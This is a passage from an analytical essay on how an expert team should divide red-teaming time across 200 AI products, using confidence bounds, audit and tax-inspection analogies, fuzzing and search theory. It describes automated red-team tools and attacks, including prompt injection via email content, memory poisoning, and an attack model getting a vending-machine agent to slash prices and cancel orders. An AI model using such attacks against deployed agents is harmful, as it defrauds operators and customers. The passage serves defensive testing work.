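Even as a bound on prompts, 0.1 per cent is too low, because prompts sent to one product tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar prompts, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 100 prompts per product and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones.

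A disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2 shows how easily rates per prompt and rates per response get confused. The company reported four harmful cases on 328 prompts, which would put the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, but as Kaur points out, nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

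For an expert tester who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, the unit is the whole campaign. It counts as one trial because the prompts are not independent, and a second trial requires someone to start afresh without knowing what happened in the first. One trial can still be very informative. Kaur compares a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones with a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from a safe one half as often. By Kaur's calculation, the campaign's failure is as good evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from the fixed set. The rates are illustrative, and laboratories rarely publish the ones needed to do this for a real campaign.

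A bound estimated from test prompts also applies only to prompts like them. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, so a low average rate provides little assurance against someone searching for a prompt that works.

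### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Software can send prompts one at a time and recalculate the failure rate after each, so testers may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who recalculates it after every prompt has many chances to get an interval that misses the true failure rate, and is certain to get one if testing continues long enough. Several papers from 2026 address this with confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

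*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a limit ε. After *n* answers, the tester calculates the observed rate and a margin *r*ₙ = √[ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ)/(2*n*)], where δ is the tolerated chance of error. Testing stops when the rate plus the margin is at or below ε, or when the rate minus the margin is above it.

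The rule is safe but requires many answers when failures are rare. For a limit of 10 per cent and δ of 5 per cent, a model that never failed would need 296 answers to pass, compared with 29 for a single check planned in advance. For a limit of 1 per cent, it would need about 32,300 instead of 299. Most of the extra answers are needed because the rule's margin is no narrower when almost all the results are clean, even though such results vary little.

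If the team will accept only an unbroken clean run, it can check results as they arrive without a statistical penalty. A product with a failure rate of 10 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of producing 29 clean results in a row, whether or not the team looks at the earlier ones. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses a bound of this kind, which the auditor updates after each sample and sets to zero at the first counterexample. The auditor also draws the test samples independently of the cases used earlier to search for failures. Red teams need the same separation, because they can't estimate how often ordinary attempts succeed from attacks that an expert selected for their success.

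Choosing the questions well can reduce the number of tests further. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to the same benchmark to decide which question to ask next, and stops once the estimate is accurate enough. *CELEUS* (2026) also stops early, but splits its allowance for error between the unasked questions in the pool and the gap between the pool and the wider population. A portfolio has the same gap, because a sample of this year's 200 products doesn't automatically support claims about those that arrive next year.

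Teams that publish many bounds need another correction. If 20 products each have a separate 95 per cent bound, and each bound has the full 5 per cent chance of error, one bound will be wrong on average. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem when choosing among candidate instructions for an AI filter. It divides the permitted error by the number of candidates and certifies them on data kept out of training. Dividing the error across the 20 products in the same way changes the rule of three's bound from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so each product needs twice as many clean tests for the same bound.

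A test that finds no harmful output can't show that a product is harmless, and better statistics won't change that. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is zero in such cases. A product that fails once in a million attempts will usually produce the same test result as a harmless one.

### How audit inspectors combine random and targeted selection

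The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. Like an expert team, it can look at only a small share of the audits, and some matter far more than others. At the largest firms, it used to choose audits mainly by risk, so its sample was not random or representative, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), an industry group. The magazine *CFO* reported that Jeanette Franzel, then a board member, described a project to add random selection as a way to get a more accurate picture of audit quality across the industry. By 2021 the PCAOB intended to select more audits at random, according to the Center's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

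In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the four biggest firms. It chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" studying emerging topics took the other four. At a small affiliate in Panama, it reviewed three audits, all chosen by risk, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young Limited Corp* (2026). That makes sense, because a random sample of one or two audits would reveal almost nothing about a firm. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, firms have no say in the selection.

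The reports on the four firms, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), give enough detail to compare the methods. The table adds up the audits with a serious deficiency, meaning inspectors thought the firm had too little evidence for its opinion.

| How the PCAOB chose the audit | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2025 |
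|---|---|---|
| By risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| At random or by the target team | 12 of 59 (20%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

In 2023, the audits that inspectors picked as risky were only slightly more likely to be deficient than the other audits inspected. Without those other audits, inspectors couldn't have seen how little the risk ranking added that year. By 2025 the ranking looked much better. The comparison is rough because the reports don't separate random picks from those of the target team, which also looks for problems.

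The random samples are also too small to show that any one firm has a low deficiency rate. KPMG, Ernst & Young and Deloitte had no deficient audits among their 12 random picks in 2025, but with 12 clean results the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the deficiency rate is 22 per cent, even before allowing for deficiencies that an inspection can miss. The PCAOB says that it draws audits at random to be unpredictable, and that its selection as a whole is not representative. Inspectors also review only part of each audit and generally concentrate on the difficult areas, so the review is targeted even when the audit was picked at random.

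The overall deficiency rate at the four firms fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the firms improved, the regulator became more lenient, or the selection process changed. The figures in the table make a change in selection a less likely explanation, because the rate also fell sharply from 2023 to 2025 among audits that inspectors had not chosen by risk. But random selection can't show whether inspectors became more lenient. An expert team comparing one year's sample with the next has to keep both its testing standard and its method of drawing products constant.

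This source of evidence may soon become less useful. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the PCAOB's mostly new board plans to look at firms' overall quality control systems instead of deficiencies in particular audits.

### How random tax audits improve the targeted ones

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to decide which other tax returns to audit. A computer program gives each return a score, called the DIF score, for how promising it is to audit. *The IRS's Intensified Audit Attack* explains that the score is based on audits in which examiners went line by line through randomly selected returns. Statistics from those audits went into the program, which compares each new return with averages for similar taxpayers. The National Research Program took over the random audits in 2002.

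One round of the programme covered 13,000 of roughly 160 million returns, according to LAist's *Random Tax Audits Return to the IRS*. In the 2013 fiscal year, the main source of face-to-face audits of small businesses and the self-employed flagged about 1.6 million returns, and the IRS selected about 77,500 of them, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015). A few thousand random audits can therefore help to direct a much larger number of targeted ones. An expert team with 200 products works on a much smaller scale, and would need several years of random checks before it could fit a reliable score to the results. It could use the results sooner to correct a bad question in its tiering form.

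The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, argued in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019) that the IRS should also use the results of its regular, targeted audits to improve the DIF score. The IRS replied that its random-audit data already supported the score and that the report's results gave it nothing to act on. Regular audits could add useful data because they are far more numerous, but they cover mostly returns that already looked suspicious. A score built on them alone would draw on little data about the kinds of return it tends to pass over. A red team that updates its tiers only from its own findings has the same problem.

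Even the random draw needs supervision. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) confirmed that the IRS used computer programs to select returns at random for two tax years, but found that the IRS had not independently chosen the seed numbers before drawing subsamples. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draw. Anyone free to choose it could try several and keep the most convenient result. For a portfolio, the easy fix is for someone outside the product teams to set the seed before anyone sees the list.

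### What random draws cost

Most products in a random sample will be harmless, so testing them can look like a waste of scarce experts' time. Class C has the least expected loss, yet testing 30 of its products well enough to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any serious flaw would take 69 expert-weeks, more than half the expert time available for the year.

But the team may only need to know whether a product is in the right class. In a day, an expert can check what data the product reads, what actions it can take and who uses it, and compare the findings with the form used to place it in class C. Thirty of these checks take six expert-weeks. If the team takes those weeks from class A, each product there gets 11.4 weeks of testing instead of 12, and the expected loss rises by about 4 units. Whether the checks are worth the added loss depends mainly on how many products are in the wrong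 class.

The IRS's experience suggests that short checks can grow into longer ones. In an early round of its random programme, it accepted 5.5 per cent of the returns as accurate and handled 3.9 per cent by letter. *National Research Program* reports that the IRS had expected more returns to need only this light treatment, and suggests that the shortfall arose partly because the sample design favoured complex, higher-income returns. Class C products should be simpler, but if ten of the 30 checks grew into full tests, the sample would take 27 expert-weeks, and the loss left in class A would rise by about 24 units instead of 4.

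A short check can also miss a misplaced product, for instance when an agent has a permission that nobody wrote down. If the expert recognises only four in five misplaced products, the rule of three becomes 3/(30 × 0.8), so the bound after 30 clean checks rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Because the expert has not attacked anything, the result covers only whether products are in the right tiers, and a correctly placed drafting aid may still have a serious flaw.

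## The third view: test everything lightly and measure coverage

A team that tests 30 randomly chosen class C products leaves the other 120 untested. People who favour breadth would use software to attack all 200 products and have the experts build the tools and check the results.

Supporters of this view start by arguing that a program can send thousands of prompts overnight, and that once it works on one product, running it on the next takes little extra work. Spreading the experts evenly was a poor plan in the example portfolio, but machine time doesn't come out of the 120 expert-weeks, so a team gives up much less by spreading it evenly.

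Many products also have flaws that a competent tester would find in the first hour, and attackers are likely to try well-known attacks first. On this view, an untested product is the worst gap because the organisation can't rule out even the simplest failure. The organisation may not even know what the product can do. Connecting it to a scanner requires someone to list the inputs it accepts and the tools it can call, which may reveal, for example, that a drafting aid can send email.

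### How one service came to test over 1,000 programs

The best evidence that a short first test finds a lot comes from fuzzing ordinary software, which means automatically feeding a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash or mishandle memory. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

The service could grow because Google and the projects divide the work. Each project's developers, who know the code, write build instructions and fuzz targets. Fuzz targets are small programs that pass the generated inputs to the code under test. Google's machines rebuild each project once a day by default, fuzz it for a short session, discard duplicate findings and file a private report of each new bug. They also check whether old bugs have returned.

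Google reported that the service found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months, and then announced rewards for projects that added fuzzing. By May 2025, the service had helped developers fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that it covered 1,320 projects by that August.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of projects and the second in 20 per cent. The share was below 5 per cent by the 26th session and then stayed around 2 per cent. The study counts trivial and serious bugs alike, but some of the early finds were serious. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding to OSS-Fuzz two image-processing programs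 that people had already fuzzed and audited widely. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues in each within hours and eventually found more than 425.

A first session is therefore worth far more than a thirtieth, which is a reason to give every product one. The comparison with AI fails when it comes to judging the results, because a fuzzer can detect a crash automatically, whereas the harm in a chatbot's answer may depend on who asked and why.

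### The parts of an automated red team

An automated red team has five parts. The objective states which harmful result counts as a success, such as making a shopping assistant reveal another customer's address. An attack generator writes or selects inputs that might produce that result, and the target is the product that receives them. A scorer checks whether each response meets the objective. Finally, people review the responses the scorer flags. Simple tools work through a fixed list of attacks, while more advanced ones use the score to choose the next attack.

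The open-source scanner garak mostly runs simple tests. Each of its "probes" sends prompts that target one kind of weakness, such as recommending software packages that don't exist, and a matching "detector" examines the responses (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024). By December 2025 garak had 33 categories of probes, usually with one to five probes in each, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Many probes send their prompts in a set order, which Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge can make an audit brittle. To address this, garak also includes a language model trained on conversations in which other models failed. This model writes each message based on the target's last reply.

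Microsoft's tool, PyRIT, is more like a kit for building tests. According to its documentation, testers can combine almost any set of prompts, attack strategy, target and scorer. Converters alter a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for instance by translating it or placing it in an image. Some strategies spread an attack over several turns, and PyRIT stores the conversation so that later prompts can build on earlier ones.

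OpenAI went further and trained a model to generate attacks. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training this model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing valid failures and the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to produce stronger and more varied attacks to be rewarded. Each training scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email, and what counted as success.

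OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in the prompt itself. This figure is weaker evidence about other attackers, because OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing. Other organisations can't use GPT-Red on their own products because OpenAI keeps it internal.

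The scorer is often the weakest part. garak's simplest detectors search for telltale phrases, so each can recognise only one known problem. Other tools use a second language model to judge the responses. Microsoft compares its AI judges' labels with human labels and adjusts the judges' instructions accordingly. But a Microsoft research group found significant validity gaps in AI judges and in common red-teaming metrics, and warned that both can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

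An inaccurate scorer also uses up experts' time. Suppose a scanner collects 4,000 responses from each product, and one response in 1,000 is harmful. If the scorer flags 90 per cent of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 44 responses per product, about 40 of them false alarms. If an expert takes six minutes to read each one, reviewing the flagged responses from all 200 products takes about 22 expert-weeks.

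That would still be worthwhile in the example portfolio. Taking 22 weeks from class A raises the expected loss there by about 18 units. Classes B and C start with a combined expected loss of 300 units, so the scan offsets this increase if it leads to the repair of 6 per cent of the serious flaws in those classes. If it caught 30 per cent, the portfolio's expected loss would fall by about 72 units overall. But if the scorer wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless responses, the review would take about 102 of the team's 120 expert-weeks.

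### Giving product teams the tools

Product teams can do much of this work themselves, as developers do for OSS-Fuzz. Microsoft gives its product teams simplified guidance for baseline assessments and central software for recording the results. Product groups also have "champions", employees who help colleagues apply the company's AI rules. Over 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on identifying how someone might attack an agent.

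Teams can run the attacks with Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a hosted service that runs PyRIT. It supplies starting prompts for each type of harm, disguises them, scores the responses and produces a scorecard showing the attack success rate. Microsoft recommends running it when a team chooses or upgrades a base model and before release.

According to its documentation, the classic version covers only text and tests for four kinds of harmful content (hateful, sexual, violent and related to self-harm). This scope suits a chatbot better than a payment agent, which could get a perfect score on all four and still pay a fraudulent invoice. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of tests for agents, covering risks such as prompt injection and privacy leaks. These tests use synthetic data and mock tools, so an agent may behave differently with real ones. Microsoft also advises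 teams to review the results before acting on them, because the AI scorer can raise false alarms.

Organisations without Microsoft's resources can start with garak. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is for a team that has just released an internal chatbot and wants to test it on hardware the team already owns.

Central experts help most when they turn a discovery into a test that every team can run. Adding an attack to garak takes only one new probe, so an expert who finds a weakness in one product can then scan the other 199 for it. Product teams can also contribute tests through Microsoft's open-source ASSERT framework, from 2026, which turns a written description of how a product should behave into repeatable tests. This lets the people who know the product decide what counts as a failure.

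### What a coverage figure leaves out

A manager with 200 scorecards will want a summary, and coverage is the obvious choice, but it does not count the remaining failures. The denominator of each coverage figure in the table includes only things that somebody has listed.

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | What the denominator leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product coverage | Products with at least one completed test | Products in the inventory | Products that nobody registered |
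| Grid coverage | Cells with at least one attempt | All applicable combinations of risk, attack type and entry point | Risks, attacks and entry points that nobody listed |
| *t*-way coverage | Combinations of values for *t* settings that occur in some test | All possible combinations of values for *t* settings | Unlisted settings and values, and combinations of more than *t* settings |
| Archive coverage | Cells that hold a successful attack | All cells in the archive | Attacks outside its categories, and variety within a cell |

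Product coverage counts a product as tested whether it received one prompt or 12 expert-weeks, so the figure means little unless the organisation also states its minimum test. Coverage can fall even when testing continues as before, because the amount to be tested grows. Shirai and colleagues found that fuzzers for Mbed TLS, an encryption library, kept running nearly the same number of lines of code while developers added more, so the share of lines covered fell steadily.

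A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without more detail. A grid with ten risks, eight attack types and five entry points, such as a chat box or an uploaded file, has 400 cells. A scanner that sends 4,000 prompts can make ten attempts in each cell and report 100 per cent coverage. If the attack in one cell works once in 100 attempts, those ten attempts have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A team can also improve its score by declaring difficult cells inapplicable, so somebody outside the team should check the exclusions.

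*t*-way coverage deals with flaws that appear only when certain settings occur together. A product with *k* settings and *v* values for each has *vᵏ* full configurations, but only C(*k*, *t*) × *vᵗ* combinations of values for *t* settings, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* settings from *k*.

Suppose an email assistant has four settings with three values each, giving 3⁴ = 81 configurations. The four settings form six pairs, and each pair can take 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, for 54 in all. Each configuration contains six of these combinations, so covering all 54 takes at least nine tests. The nine below are enough.

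| Test | Language | Attachment | Memory | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | None | Off | Read |
| 2 | English | PDF | One session | Send |
| 3 | English | Image | Long-term | Draft |
| 4 | Spanish | None | One session | Draft |
| 5 | Spanish | PDF | Long-term | Read |
| 6 | Spanish | Image | Off | Send |
| 7 | Swahili | None | Long-term | Send |
| 8 | Swahili | PDF | Off | Draft |
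| 9 | Swahili | Image | One session | Read |

The saving grows with the number of settings. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 configurations but only 405 pairs of values.

These nine tests achieve 100 per cent two-way coverage but include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. They would miss a flaw that appears only when the assistant reads Swahili in an image and has permission to send. Two-way coverage also doesn't account for the wording of an attack or the order of a conversation, so each test should be a batch of attempts in that configuration.

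Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a method for generating varied attacks. It stores prompts in a grid, with types of harm on one axis and styles of attack on the other. The program takes a stored prompt, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and keeps the new version if a judging model rates it more effective than the prompt already there. Without the grid, the search might produce hundreds of versions of one successful trick. RainbowPlus, a 2025 successor, stores several prompts in each cell.

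A high score in such an archive means that many kinds of attack succeeded against the product, while a high score in a testing grid means only that testers tried many kinds. Testers can also measure variety by the average difference between pairs of prompts, but that doesn't show what share of possible attacks they have tried.

### Human and automated testing compared

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public site where the security company Dreadnode sets hacking puzzles. The records cover 400 days to March 2025 and 30 puzzles involving language models, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. The researchers classified sessions as manual or automated from features such as volume and regular timing, and used two language models to judge less obvious cases.

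They then checked whether each user eventually solved each puzzle the user attempted. Users succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases where they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent where they worked only by hand. Only 347 cases, about 5 per cent, involved automation. The success rate was 76.9 per cent in the 160 purely automated cases and 63.1 per cent in the 187 that mixed both methods.

The gap probably overstates what automation adds, because users chose their own method and those able to write an attack script may be better attackers anyway. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, against 8 for manual ones, and one succeeded on its 614th attempt. That persistence is a real advantage of software, but people who stop after eight attempts don't show what a specialist could do in a week. Some results for individual puzzles also depend on very few people. On one, automation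 succeeded 75 per cent of the time and manual work 8 per cent, but only about four users had automated it.

When manual attempts did succeed, they were usually faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues say manual attempts were 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of these medians is nearly eight. They also point out that few people would automate a puzzle they could solve by hand in a few minutes, so the quick manual solutions come disproportionately from easy puzzles.

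OpenAI reported a much larger gap. It recreated a prompt-injection contest in which the malicious instructions arrived through material the model read. Human red teamers and GPT-Red separately proposed attacks on GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. OpenAI did not report how much time each side spent, so the result doesn't give a value per hour.

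In both comparisons, the attackers began with a defined goal and a clear test of success. Software did better at the search, but neither comparison tested whether software could choose the goal.

### What still needs experts

Someone has to judge whether a response is dangerous, and in specialist fields few people can. A product engineer, and perhaps an AI judge, may not know whether an answer about a pathogen would help somebody make a weapon or only repeats a textbook. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that because red teaming has no standard measure of success, automation should complement human judgement instead of replacing it. Specialists can label examples for a scorer so that their judgement covers more responses, but somebody without their knowledge can't check whether the scorer has learned the right distinction.

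Chains of weaknesses are also hard to scan for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* calls PyRIT an effective "force multiplier" for testing how the language models inside agents respond to malicious influence. But the model is only one component of an agent, and the harm may appear in another component or at a later time. Microsoft's AI Red Team has been studying attacks that make a system remember false information. A scanner that starts a new conversation for each attempt would miss the effects of such an attack.

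Automation is starting to handle some of these cases. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel a different customer's order. OpenAI had helped it a lot by giving it a description of the system and letting it watch the simulated agent's tool calls. Preparing a description and a simulation for each of 200 products would take considerable work, some of it by experts.

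Finding new kinds of harm is even harder to automate, because a scorer checks only for the harms in its instructions. A scan for hateful, sexual or violent content, for example, would not have flagged the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which at its best succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, but it was a new way to cause failures that OpenAI had already defined.

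Fuzzing has a similar limit. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a security researcher's audit of three projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for a long time, which found critical bugs that had survived for years. Running the same fuzz targets for longer may not help, because those targets never reach some of the code. Google (2024) used AI to write new targets and found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of them, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Similarly, an expert team that has scanned its whole portfolio will often gain more by writing a new objective, or having an AI propose one, than by running the old scan for longer.

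## The fourth view: spend the next hour where it should find most

An expert finds less with each additional week on the same product. In the example portfolio, the first week on a class A product removes about 11 units of expected loss, and the tenth removes about 1.2. Fixed tiers don't adjust for this. If four weeks of testing find no serious flaw in a class A product, the chance that it has one falls from 50 to 27 per cent, but a team that follows its January ranking still spends another eight weeks on it.

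On the fourth view, the experts should spend their next hour on the product with the highest yield, meaning the flaws they expect to find there, weighted by harm. Dangerous products still come first, because a flaw in one of them does more damage. Once the experts have tested those so much that a less dangerous, untouched product has a higher yield, they should switch to that product.

In software testing, returns fall quickly, as they did in OSS-Fuzz after the first few sessions. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines find the known bugs in half the time, but that each further bug found within a day might require doubling the machines again. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that teams of human bug hunters are more effective when they spread their effort across many targets before going deep on any of them.

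### Koopman's rule for finding submarines

The mathematics of this view comes from the Second World War. In 1942 a US Navy research group was working on the German submarine threat in the Atlantic. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined it in 1943 and, with a few colleagues, turned its scattered results into a theory of search, according to *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001). The group's 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, was classified, but Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) gave an open account of how to distribute effort.

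Koopman's searcher has a map showing how likely the target is to be in each area, a limited amount of effort, and a formula for the chance that a given amount of effort finds the target if it is in the area searched. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the formula. Suppose a ship's lookouts effectively sweep a strip of width *w*, and the ship follows a path of length *s* through an area of size *R* that contains the target. If the path is divided into *N* short pieces that point in unrelated directions, the lookouts have a chance of *ws*/(*NR*) of finding the target on each piece, so the chance that they miss it on every piece is [1 − *ws*/(*NR*)]ᴺ. For large *N* this approaches exp(−*ws*/*R*), and the chance of finding the target is 1 − exp(−*ws*/*R*).

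The example portfolio uses this formula, with *at* in place of *ws*/*R*. A finding rate of 0.25 means that in one week an expert checks the equivalent of a quarter of the places where a flaw could be, counting repeats. Engler calls the assumption of a random path conservative but realistic, because navigation errors make even a systematic search partly random. Testers also repeat work without knowing it.

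Suppose that a submarine is in one of two equal areas, with a chance of 80 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. All the ships should start in the first area, rather than split four to one, and stay until they have swept 1.39 times its size, which is ln(0.8/0.2). If they have found nothing by then, the submarine is equally likely to be in either area, and they should divide their remaining effort equally. An area gets no effort until the chance that the submarine is in each likelier area has fallen to the same level.

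Philip Morse, one of the wartime researchers, later called this logarithmic rule their most important formula. In *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (1977), he added that much of the later mathematical elaboration had done little to help anyone conduct an actual search.

### The same rule for a portfolio

If a product has a chance *p* of a serious flaw that would cause a loss *L*, and testers find such a flaw at a rate *a* per week, then *t* weeks of testing reduce the expected loss by *Lp*[1 − exp(−*at*)]. The value of a little more time is the slope of this curve, *Lpa* exp(−*at*).

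Suppose that one more hour would remove 3 units per week on one product and 1 unit per week on another. Moving an hour from the second product to the first would then lower the portfolio's expected loss. The team can keep making such moves until the last hour on every tested product has the same value, λ. No untested product should offer more than λ for its first hour, or the team would move an hour there too. The best plan therefore satisfies

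*Lpa* exp(−*at*) = λ for every tested product, and *Lpa* ≤ λ for every untested one.

Solving the first condition for time gives *t* = (1/*a*) ln(*Lpa*/λ). The team then chooses λ so that the times add up to its capacity. Because each curve flattens as testing continues, no other plan can do better.

A portfolio differs from an ocean search in that many products can have flaws at once and some flaws do more harm than others. Neither difference changes the mathematics, because the total is still a sum of separate curves. Iida (1984) had already assigned a different reward to finding the target in each of several boxes, using the same exponential formula for detection.

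### The best plan for the example portfolio

The first hour of testing has a value of 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 units per week in class A, 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 in class B and 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 in class C. If the team tests only classes A and B, the times must satisfy

10 × 4 ln(12.5/λ) + 40 × 2 ln(3/λ) = 120.

This gives λ ≈ 1.78. Each class A product gets 4 ln(12.5/1.78), or about 7.8 weeks, and each class B product gets 2 ln(3/1.78), or about 1.05 weeks. Class C gets nothing, because even its first hour is worth only 0.4.

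| Plan | Weeks per class A product | Weeks per class B product | Weeks per class C product | Expected loss removed, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 159 |
| Class A only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 475 |
| Equal value of the last hour | 7.8 | 1.05 | 0 | 527 |

Compared with testing only class A, the new plan loses about 46 units in class A and gains about 98 in class B, a net improvement of 11 per cent with the same staff. Moving from an equal split to a simple ranking gains far more, so a team with no ranking should make one before it considers λ.

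The plan can be carried out in stages. The first 57 expert-weeks all go to class A. By then each of its products has had 5.7 weeks, and another hour there is worth no more than a first hour in class B. After that, a third of each added week goes to class A and two-thirds to class B. The team could stop at any point and would still have made the best use of the time spent. Class C would get its first hour only if the team had about 299 expert-weeks, two and a half times its capacity. A manager can also use λ in a hiring decision, since one more expert-week would remove about 1.8 units.

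A wrong input reduces the plan's benefit less than one might expect. If an exploited class A flaw caused a loss of 50 units instead of 100, the best plan would give each class A product 6.0 weeks and each class B product 1.5. A team that kept to 7.8 and 1.05 would remove about 312 units, compared with 321 under the best plan. The difference is small because, near the best plan, the last hours on different products have similar values, so moving some of them changes the total little. For the same reason, the team can round to eight weeks for each class A product and one for each class B product, which still adds up to 120 weeks and loses about a tenth of a unit. Putting a product in the wrong class is a more serious error.

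All these plans fix the times in January. The team can do better by reacting to what it finds. Each product here has at most one serious flaw, so an expert who finds it in week three can leave at once, and the time saved can go to products that have tested clean so far. This raises the average loss removed to roughly 580 units. Koopman's searchers could not gain this way because finding the submarine ended the search, and Engler notes that replanning after a failed search only reproduced the original plan.

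Real products often have several flaws, and finding one early may be a sign of careless engineering and more flaws. If so, the expert should stay with that product. An organisation can't use the formula alone to decide whether the expert should stay or leave, because the answer depends on how flaws cluster in its own products.

### Where the smooth curve fails

The rule depends on diminishing returns. Koopman's result used an exponential formula, which De Guenin thought had definite drawbacks outside military searches. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the result beyond that formula, and according to Frost and Stone, his version covers any detection curve that keeps flattening. An expert's first days on an unfamiliar agent may not fit even this condition, because the expert spends them getting access, reading documentation and learning what the tools do.

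Suppose the experts spend half a week on this preparation for each product and find nothing in that time. Preparing all 40 class B products would use 20 expert-weeks. The team would do better to test about 18 of them for 1.3 weeks each after the preparation, while giving each class A product about 8.2 weeks. This plan removes about 488 units. Start-up costs make it better to test fewer products more deeply, and in practice 1.05 weeks is probably too little time for each of 40 chatbots.

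Koopman did not expect anyone to follow an optimum exactly, because real operations face constraints too varied for any formula. He valued the theory as a guide to which changes would help and which efforts were hopeless. Simple plans can also come close to the optimum. Frost and Stone report that, for one common type of map, searching a single well-chosen rectangle evenly comes within 3 per cent of the best possible chance of success.

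Some evidence suggests that search theory helps in practice. In the late 1970s the US Navy planned some of its searches for Soviet submarines in the Pacific by hand and others with a program based on search theory. By one definition of success, 73 per cent of 48 computer-planned searches succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of 157 manual ones. The program also used records of past submarine movements and reports from underwater sensors, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the allocation rule.

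### Learning the inputs while testing

An expert team rarely knows *p* or *a* for a product it has never tested. The team can learn them by testing, but this may take time away from a product already known to be productive. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one.

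A simple method called ε-greedy picks the option that has performed best so far most of the time, and a random option in a small fixed share of turns. If the team kept 5 per cent of its year for random picks, it would have six expert-weeks for them, enough for 30 one-day checks on class C. The fourth view has to include this part of the second, because a team that only follows its current estimates will never test class C and so never correct its estimate for that class.

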